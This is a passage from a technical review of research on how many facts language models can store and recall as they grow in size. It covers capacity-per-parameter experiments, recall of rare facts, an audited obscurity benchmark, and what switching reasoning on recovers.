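Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter and Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 both come from GPT-2-style models trained at 16-bit precision. Morris and colleagues say the lower estimate was made by quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss of their 16-bit models before quantizing any of them.

The models trained on biographies also have to learn some English, which the 2-bit figure does not include. This probably has little effect on the result, because Allen-Zhu and Li again found a peak of about 2 bits when they repeated the experiment with random codes in place of cities and employers, in a single fixed sentence pattern.

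The length of training may matter more. One of Morris and colleagues' models, with 6.9 million parameters, could store about 35,000 strings, and their training runs would have repeated each string in a set of that size more than 50,000 times. However, Basareh and colleagues allowed nearly as many exposures and still found only about 2 bits per parameter. Their standard was stricter because a model had to get every fact right, whereas a loss-based measure also counts partly learned facts.

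The form of the task also seems to make a large difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and finds 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity again grew in proportion to model size, but at less than a quarter of the rate for random strings. In a string, the same tokens always follow one another, while a model has to be able to recall a biographical fact from a person's name in many different sentences. None of these experiments isolates a single cause of the differences in capacity. For questions about facts, 2 bits per parameter is the more relevant figure, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured it on material that resembles such facts and checked that their models could answer questions about it.

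### Facts from real databases

Invented facts are unusually uniform. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead used a commercial table of 10 million real companies, with details such as founding date, legal representative and registered capital. They defined capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which a model could recall at least 95 per cent. For models of up to half a billion parameters, capacity grew linearly with size. It also grew with more passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately.

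They then extended the line to Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, and estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, to memorise all of it in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact. The estimate extrapolates a very long way. Longer training should lower it, because the models had not reached their full capacity after 100 passes, but ordinary pretraining repeats most facts far fewer than 100 times, which would raise it.

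Lu and colleagues also found that their models stored related facts inefficiently. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Learning the difference between two companies' founding dates also took as much capacity as learning an unrelated fact, even when the model was learning both dates. Only closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and its type code, were easier to learn together. These models therefore needed considerably more storage than the joint entropy of the facts requires.

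Better training may overcome part of this. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of facts per training step, facts that followed from others used as much capacity as independent ones. When they searched more widely over training settings, models that learned symmetrical relations, or relations derived from two others, could be narrower than models that learned the same number of unrelated facts.

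*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) examines how large a model must be before it stops getting its own training facts wrong. Each fact appeared only once per pass through the training data. To get no more than 5 per cent of the facts wrong, a model had to be about ten times the size usually considered the best use of a computing budget, and it needed 20 or more passes. For a model of a given size, adding facts increased the error rate.

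Even on a sample of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. It had 1.6 billion parameters, or roughly 250 per fact, so lack of capacity is very unlikely to be the reason. Part of the error came from choosing answers at random according to the model's probabilities. Always giving the most probable answer cut the error to about 1.5 per cent, but the model then named fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several, such as the tracks on an album. Long training also eventually made the models worse at facts they had not seen, on which they were wrong at least half of the time.

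### From parameters to biographies

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. A biography contains 47.6 bits, excluding the name, so the model can store 2,000,000,000 / 47.6 ≈ 42 million biographies. A model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or about 294 million biographies.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | People, 1 billion parameters | People, 7 billion parameters |
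|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for random strings | 3.6 | 76 million | 529 million |
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 42 million | 294 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 21 million | 147 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million | 103 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimate that these texts total no more than about 20 billion words, but their figure of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word is a guess. The largest models in their main experiments had half a billion parameters, so the figures for 7 billion parameters also rest on extrapolation.

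Filling a model with biographies of 42 million people, at 1,000 exposures each and roughly 100 tokens per biography, would take about 4 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model would need about 29 trillion, nearly twice the 15 trillion Meta used to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Rare facts appear perhaps once or twice in ordinary training text, and the model has to learn much else from that text. The 2-bit rate is therefore best read as an upper limit for facts that a model has seen often, when it uses its capacity for nothing else.

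### Facts mixed with other text

Allen-Zhu and Li made a first attempt to measure this competition in 2024. An eighth of their training tokens came from the biographies they wanted a model to learn, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of which appeared no more than once. These stood in for junk such as the serial numbers on many web pages. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models had stored up to 20 times fewer bits about them than models trained on clean data. With a 20-fold reduction, a model with 1 billion parameters would store the biographies of about 1 million people instead of 21 million. Longer training helped, but even after 1,000 exposures the models stored 1.3 times fewer bits than models trained on clean data had stored after 100.

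When the other seven eighths of the training text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models learned the useful biographies as well as they did without the junk. Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the harm from more varied junk by putting a special marker in front of each useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. With the marker, junk cut the amount the models stored after 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20, and after 300 exposures they matched models trained on clean data for 100. The models learned to store more from the labelled text just by training on the mixture, with no explanation that the marker meant reliable information.

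The junk in this experiment was also a collection of random facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead mixed biographies with educational web pages, which is closer to real training. Recall rose sharply once biographies made up a large enough share of the text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 per cent of the text, but about 80 per cent of their facts when they made up 40 per cent. Model size had a similar threshold, below which models recalled almost nothing and above which recall quickly rose past 60 per cent.

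Below the threshold, even heavy repetition did not help. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 320,000 biographies, showing it each one about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them. The biographies contain roughly 15 million bits, and 70 million parameters could in principle hold 140 million, so the model had enough capacity for these facts but used it for something else.

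Gu and colleagues explain this by what the model gains from each bit of storage. Suppose a fact accounts for a share f of the predictions in training. Storing one more bit about it reduces the average loss by f. The loss on web text falls with the model's capacity M roughly as A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants, so one more bit spent on web text reduces the loss by αA × M^(−α−1). A model that makes the best use of its capacity stores the fact only if

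f > αA / M^(α+1)

A small model gains more from using its capacity for grammar and common patterns than for rare facts. As M grows, the remaining gains from those patterns shrink, and rarer facts become worth storing. All the biographies in the experiment appeared equally often, so they became worth storing at the same value of M, which produced the sudden jump.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on biographies that appeared with different frequencies. From the loss on web text, they had predicted that the threshold would fall as M^(−1.28), and they measured M^(−1.15). At the measured rate, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer. The theory assumes fully trained models, and real text contains facts of many kinds and frequencies, so the threshold's overall effect should be smoother than in the experiment. But the threshold may well determine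 whether a small model learns an individual rare fact. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

A small model may therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. When Gu and colleagues removed almost half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the others more often, a 410-million-parameter model's recall rose from almost zero to about 40 per cent. They also restated facts briefly, by adding entries with only a name, a birth date and an occupation to a set of Wikipedia biographies. When these entries amounted to 30 per cent of the length of the original set, a model learned 20 times as many facts.

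Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, turned this into a general method. They show that whenever the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer than its capacity allows, and that the shortfall grows when some facts are much more frequent than others. Their method uses the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even fact frequencies. Trained this way on Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

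In this comparison, using more than ten times as many parameters with standard training yielded only about 1.3 times as many of these facts, far less than the proportional growth in the experiments on clean biographies. Choosing the data more carefully lets a small model use more of its capacity, but it leaves out facts that a larger model might have had room for.

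## Recall of rare facts in released models of different sizes

In the training experiments, researchers chose the facts and knew how often a model saw each one. Comparing released models can show whether size also limits recall under ordinary training conditions, but the cause of a difference is harder to identify because large and small models differ in many ways besides size.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compared four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them to answer questions without consulting any documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, accuracy rose with every step in size, from 29.1 to 50.1 per cent. On Natural Questions, which come from web searches, it rose only from 25.9 to 32.6 per cent.

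Roberts and colleagues gave the largest model further training on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out. This raised its TriviaQA score by 10.4 points, more than the 6.7 points gained by going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters. They also read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and found that only 62 per cent were wrong. Of the rest, 20 gave the right answer in different words, 20 gave a correct answer that was missing from the answer key, and 17 responded to questions that couldn't be answered without more context.

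These results did not explain which facts a model of a given size would learn. Roberts and colleagues noted that ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of public training data to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For the question of which city Dante was born in, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

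Recall rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. Size mattered even for very common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

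Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time leaving out every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had few, so accuracy had little room to fall. This is strong evidence that mentions in the training text cause recall and do not merely correlate with it.

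When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy in the BLOOM family rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people who could read the text. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, so the estimate is best taken to mean only that the number is impractically large.

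### Popular and obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article as a rough guide to how often people write about it, because few developers publish their training text. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by applying templates to 16 kinds of fact in Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. They then tested ten models, ranging from one with 1.3 billion parameters to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

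GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for a model with 20 billion parameters. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the gap shrank to 3 percentage points, with GPT-3 scoring 19 per cent and the 20-billion-parameter model 16 per cent. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 15 per cent. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can recall facts about somewhat less popular subjects, but that no model of practical size would recall many facts about the least popular ones.

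Guessing makes these low scores harder to interpret. A model can often infer someone's country from their name, and "red" is a good guess for many questions about colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and had no clear connection with popularity. If most of the 15 per cent came from guesses, the extra four points for GPT-3 could be a large relative increase in the facts it actually recalled.

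Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size. They found that it helped a lot with questions about rare facts, though it would not solve the problem. The two teams measured rarity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither could test an open model with more than 176 billion parameters.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes cover a much wider range of sizes. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 generated about 400 of them, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model cannot reliably generate questions about facts it cannot recall. Most of the others come from Wikidata and databases of computer science researchers.

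Li graded how obscure each question was by testing it on six "landmark" models of increasing capability. Each question went into the tier of the first landmark that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. If one landmark got a question right and a more capable one got it wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15 per cent of the candidates.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
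|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Research field of Jeffrey Helt | 7.7 |
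| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 2.2 |

In the revised version of the test, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail earns half a point. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

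score ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and the score is a percentage. The line gives about 40 per cent for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56 per cent for one with 100 billion and 72 per cent for one with a trillion. Doubling a model's size adds roughly 4.8 points.

Size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in these scores, but Li had excluded some outliers that abstained too often or seemed to have lost knowledge in post-training. Across the 100 open models with published sizes and release dates, size accounts for 81 per cent.

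Across the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explains 67 per cent of the variation in recall, while active parameter count explains 41 per cent. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's training experiments.

### Why the S-curves add up to a nearly straight line

Within a single tier, recall follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low while models are too small, rises quickly over a certain range of sizes and then levels off. Li describes the share of questions that a model with N parameters answers correctly as

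share = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

L is the level at which recall flattens, k sets how steeply it rises, and m is the value of log N at which it reaches half of L. Google's Gemma 3 models show several of these curves at different stages. All figures are percentages.

| Gemma 3 model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 30 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14.3 |
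| 1 billion | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 33.0 |
| 12 billion | 97 | 94 | 48 | 24 | 7 | 40.0 |
| 27 billion | 98 | 98 | 64 | 36 | 15 | 46.5 |

Between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, most of the gain comes from tiers 1 to 3. Between 12 billion and 27 billion, tiers 1 and 2 are nearly saturated, and most of the gain comes from tiers 3 to 5. The average keeps rising because larger models begin to answer questions in the higher tiers as improvement on the lower tiers levels off.

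The spacing of the curves determines the slope of the line. Each tier adds a seventh of the total, or 14.3 points, as it goes from no correct answers to all correct. To gain 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, models have to answer one more full tier correctly every 14.3 / 15.9 ≈ 0.9 of a tenfold step, or about every eightfold increase. The five open landmark models are about sevenfold apart in size on average, so new tiers come within reach at roughly that rate.

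The straight line is therefore partly a product of the test's design. The test has 200 questions in every tier, although far more facts are as obscure as the founding year of Eliot, Maine, than as familiar as the capital of Norway. A gain of 15.9 points could represent a very large number of additional facts. The line is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size.

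The S-curves also make it risky to extrapolate from small models. On tier 5, Gemma 3 scored 6 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 15 per cent with 27 billion. With parameter count on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through these two results reaches 64 per cent at about 900 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 scored 64 per cent with 671 billion. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, but that hardly explains an error of more than a thousandfold. Kandpal and colleagues' huge estimate and Mallen and colleagues' pessimism about the long tail may have a similar cause, since the models available in 2022 were probably still on the flat early part of the curve for the rarest facts.

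The scores at the bottom of the range need some caution. The smallest Gemma model scored 17 per cent on tier 5, more than the 27-billion-parameter version, although it scored only 30 per cent on tier 1. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, scored 18 per cent on tier 7, slightly more than GPT-5. Such small models almost certainly do not know these facts, so the points must come from lucky guesses or lenient grading. Li accepts that guesses contribute to tier 7 and that at least nine of its questions are too easy. Tiers 3 to 5 are much better evidence about size, because their scores range from almost zero to over 80 per cent.

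### Testing the densing law

Small models have improved quickly on many other tests. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this improvement as capability density, a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model with standard training would need to get the same scores. A model with 2.4 billion parameters that performs like a 7-billion-parameter reference model has a density of about 2.9.

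Among 29 open models, the highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues used five tests, which were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and four others covering logic, mathematics and programming. None of the tests asked models to produce rare facts. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. The reference models they trained had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of larger models were extrapolated.

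If the same law applied to rare facts, a new model should recall about as much as a model ten times its size did a year earlier. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by fitting their scores to both size and release date. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the law predicts that models of a fixed size should gain

14.9 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points per month

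where 14.9 is the gain per tenfold increase in size for these 100 models. The measured gain was 0.13 points per month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed size.

The result does not rule out slow progress. At the upper end of the interval, models of a given size would gain about 4 points in a year, enough to match an older model a little less than twice their size, whereas the densing law predicts that they would match one about eleven times their size. Scores have risen slowly across successive versions of Gemma. Gemma 2 scored 42.8 per cent with 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 scored 46.5 per cent with the same number, and Gemma 4 scored 47.0 per cent with 31 billion.

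Xiao and colleagues tracked the best model at each date, while Li tracked the average, so Li's test is not an exact counterpart of the densing law. A few models recall far more than their size suggests. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but recalls as much as the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. The best ratio of recall to size may therefore have improved more than the average has.

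Comparing models only by active parameters could easily make extra storage look like more efficient storage, because newer models are more often mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters that the active count leaves out. On that measure, recall does seem to improve quickly, and Li found a gain of 0.84 points per month.

### What makes a fact likely to be known

Most of the models Li tested have private training data, so Li could not count relevant documents as Kandpal and colleagues had done. Li instead compared the share of models that recalled a fact with public measures of its subject's prominence.

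For institutions, landmarks and places, recall correlated at 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia language editions that had an article on the subject. Among the 78 questions with English page-view data, recall correlated at 0.77 with page views, and the number of language editions added no information beyond page views. English page views are probably a better guide to how much people write about a subject in English, but they measure interest in the subject rather than how often the particular fact is mentioned.

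In the questions about computer scientists, fame was only loosely related to recall. Citation counts and the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has, together explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Almost no models recognised researchers with very few citations, and on average only 59 per cent recognised each of the 32 researchers with at least 10,000.

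Researchers known for a popular piece of software or a named method were recognised more often. All the models recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations in the database but helped create FlashAttention, a widely used way of speeding up transformers. Li attributes this to tutorials, course materials and software documentation, which repeat such a person's name next to their work. Researchers with common East Asian surnames were recognised about half as often as those with unique names, after accounting for citations. Documents about several people with the same name may give a model conflicting associations.

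Li bases much of this explanation on a close look at only 20 researchers. In most of the cases chosen as famous but unrecognised, the citation database had credited the researcher with a namesake's work. Kandpal and colleagues provide stronger evidence from direct counts, which also show that a model is more likely to know a fact if many documents connect that particular answer with its subject.

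### The audit of the size estimates

The first version of Incompressible Knowledge Probes attracted attention mainly for its estimates of how large closed models are. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so Li used the line to estimate each model's size from its score. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then reran the analysis and found serious problems with the scoring and the questions.

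The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so small models that guessed often could score below zero on the hard tiers. The paper said these negative scores would be kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of small models and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a slightly higher score corresponds to a much larger model, so the change inflated the size estimates for the best models.

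The auditors also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9 per cent, as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these concerned researchers or places that share a name with others. Putnam, for example, is both a town in Connecticut and a county in Florida, so a question about when "Putnam" was founded has no single answer. Removing these questions and restoring negative scores lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The auditors did not consider this estimate reliable either. They took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices.

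The author accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before publication. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters across a dozen combinations of scoring rules and calibration models. The author agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

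In the revised version, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the rule that replaced negative scores with zero has no effect. Li also excluded 89 ambiguous or wrong questions, leaving 1,311, and reported ranges instead of single figures. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Even with the cleaned questions, restoring the one-point penalty gives an estimate of 4.9 trillion if negative scores are set to zero and 1.5 trillion if they are not.

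Removing the penalty makes the test favour models that guess over those that abstain. A two-point penalty lowers the estimated size of GPT-4.1, which rarely abstains, from 2.2 trillion parameters to 1.3 trillion. It raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often abstains, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion.

Errors in the answer key can also make a question seem more obscure than it is. When Li corrected wrong answers in tier 7, every affected question moved down to tier 5, because the grader had been marking some models' right answers wrong.

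The flat trend over time held up best in the audit. The auditors allowed for differences between companies and model families, left out models with reasoning switched on, removed the landmark models and tried both ways of handling negative scores. In every check, scores at a fixed model size rose or fell by at most 0.4 points per month, far less than the densing law predicts.

After the auditors' corrections, size still explained about 80 per cent of the variation in recall among open models. In the revised version, Li estimated the size of each of the 93 open models from a line fitted to the other 92. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size.

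Total parameter count still predicted recall better than active parameter count, but the difference was smaller than it first seemed. Active counts cover a narrower range, which by itself weakens the correlation. In the first version, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

### Size, data and abstention

The models in each of these comparisons differ in more than parameter count. Developers generally train larger models with more computation and more text, and may choose the text more carefully, so part of the 15.9-point gain could come from these differences. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. The BLOOM models all learned from the same text, as did the GPT-Neo models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, and recall rose with size in both families. The training experiments with invented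 biographies give more direct evidence that adding parameters raises capacity when the data stay the same.

Developers have tended to train newer small models on much more text than older ones, but recall at a given size has barely improved. More text alone is therefore unlikely to explain why large models know more. Even so, small models may not have reached the limit of what their parameters can hold. Developers may have used much of the additional training to improve programming and mathematics, which are more commercially valuable than recalling rare facts such as the founding years of towns. Ye and colleagues' experiments with selected training data suggest that small models could recall more facts if developers made this a priority.

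Post-training can also change a model's score without changing its size. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 58.9 per cent, but a version further trained by another developer scored only 38.4 per cent. That version gave hardly any wrong answers on the hard tiers, so most of the difference comes from abstentions. Abstentions earn no points, but the parameters may still encode many of the missing facts, so a low score from a model that often abstains sets only a lower limit on how many facts its parameters encode.

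## What switching reasoning on recovers

A model can fail a closed-book question because its parameters never stored the fact (an "empty shelf") or because it fails to recall a fact they do store (a "lost key"). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each happens. In one of its examples, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when asked where the rock band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

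### Testing encoding and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers show it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. They also show it the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Developers very probably trained all these models on Wikipedia, so both tasks resemble the setting in which the model encountered the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model gets either task right in more than half of its graded responses. The researchers turn reasoning off for both tasks because the model might otherwise work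 out the name from other facts.

The recall test uses four closed-book questions. Two ask for the bassist, and the other two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. In each direction, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language. Each model answers the questions once with reasoning off and once with reasoning on. It counts as knowing the fact only if it gets more than half of its graded responses right on all four questions. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions.

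Thirteen models answered every question eight times in each mode, producing about 4.5 million responses, which another language model graded. Abstentions and partly correct answers don't count towards a question's grade, so a model that often abstains is penalized less here than on Li's probes, where an abstention scores zero.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and dropped a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions had more than one answer. They then manually checked 237 facts with a question that four strong models had all failed, and removed 43 as faulty.

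### What 13 models had encoded

The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled in either mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
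| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

Larger models encoded far more facts. The share of facts that a model neither encoded nor produced by reasoning fell from 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model to 23 per cent for the largest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the test, had encoded 95 and 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 still failed to recall 34 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 per cent. Reasoning cut these shares to 12 and 11 per cent.

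In the seven of 13 models with special training in reasoning, switching reasoning on recovered about 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues report this share as 5 to 15 per cent in one place and 5 to 20 in another, and their detailed results give 4 to 19. The upper end is based on few facts in the strongest models. GPT-5's 17 per cent, for example, is only about 17 facts. Some of these answers may be inferences or good guesses, and others may be encoded facts that both encoding tasks missed.

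This is roughly what the data-processing inequality would lead one to expect, because reasoning can bring out only information that the parameters already hold.

Larger Gemma models seem to recall a larger share of the facts they have encoded, based on figures from Calderon and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled 6 per cent of these facts, the 4-billion model 24 per cent, the 12-billion model 37 per cent and the 27-billion model 47 per cent. The researchers nevertheless conclude that increasing a Gemma model's size improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can recall. The larger models have more recall failures in total mainly because they have encoded many more facts.

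### How much the scoring widens the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. This difference alone can create a gap between the number of facts encoded and the number known. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each task and question, independently of the rest. It would pass at least one of the two tasks 96 per cent of the time, but answer all four questions correctly only 41 per cent of the time.

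The real effect must be much smaller, because a model that gets one question about a fact right usually gets the others right too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts on the two questions that follow Wikipedia's order, 74 per cent on the two reversed questions, and about 65 per cent on all four. If only the questions in Wikipedia's order counted, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would drop from 35 to 17 per cent, so also requiring the reversed questions accounts for half of the gap.

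The researchers varied the passing mark but kept the one-of-two and all-four rules. Even when a model had to answer a question correctly in practically every response, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and they still recalled more than 10 per cent of them only with reasoning. Good evidence therefore shows that strong models fail to recall many encoded facts directly, but the exact share depends on how one defines knowing a fact.

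The encoding tasks also give a model about a hundred words of the article. The researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from this text, but the text still narrows the possibilities, so the model may have made educated guesses at some of the facts counted as encoded.

A more important limit is that WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, so they are fairly prominent. On the sixth of Li's seven tiers of obscurity, GPT-5 scored only 44 per cent. The finding that leading models have encoded nearly everything applies to facts like WikiProfile's and should not be extended to obscure ones.

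### Unpopular subjects and reversed questions

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed articles and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed, but it directly recalled only 63 per cent and 85 per cent of those encoded facts, respectively. Reasoning added 20 points for the least-viewed articles and 11 for the most-viewed, which narrowed the gap from 22 points to 13.

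In a model as strong as Gemini 3 Pro, many failures on moderately rare facts seem to be failures to recall facts the model has stored. Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. had found that models do badly on rare facts, and many readers took this to mean that the models had not stored them. That may well have been right for the models available in 2022, which were much weaker.

Reversed questions show a similar pattern. Researchers call models' difficulty with them the reversal curse. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and by 12 on questions in Wikipedia's order, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

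In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have stored the association in both directions. A simpler possibility is that the models use only the original direction. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall who played bass in that band and check whether the name matches the one in the question. Reasoning could help in much the same way, by producing candidates that the model then checks. Lu and colleagues' training experiments also give some reason to doubt that the models store both directions, since storing a fact in both directions took as much capacity as storing two unrelated facts.

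### Better recall or more varied guesses

Reasoning might raise scores without improving recall. If it only makes a model's answers more varied, the model will give the right one more often when it has several attempts. Gekhman et al. and Calderon et al. studied this question in different ways.

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They gave these models the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" For each question they drew 100 answers with reasoning off and 100 with it on, and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is

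pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a question with 3 correct answers among 100 samples, pass@1 is 3 per cent, pass@10 is about 27 per cent and pass@100 is 100 per cent.

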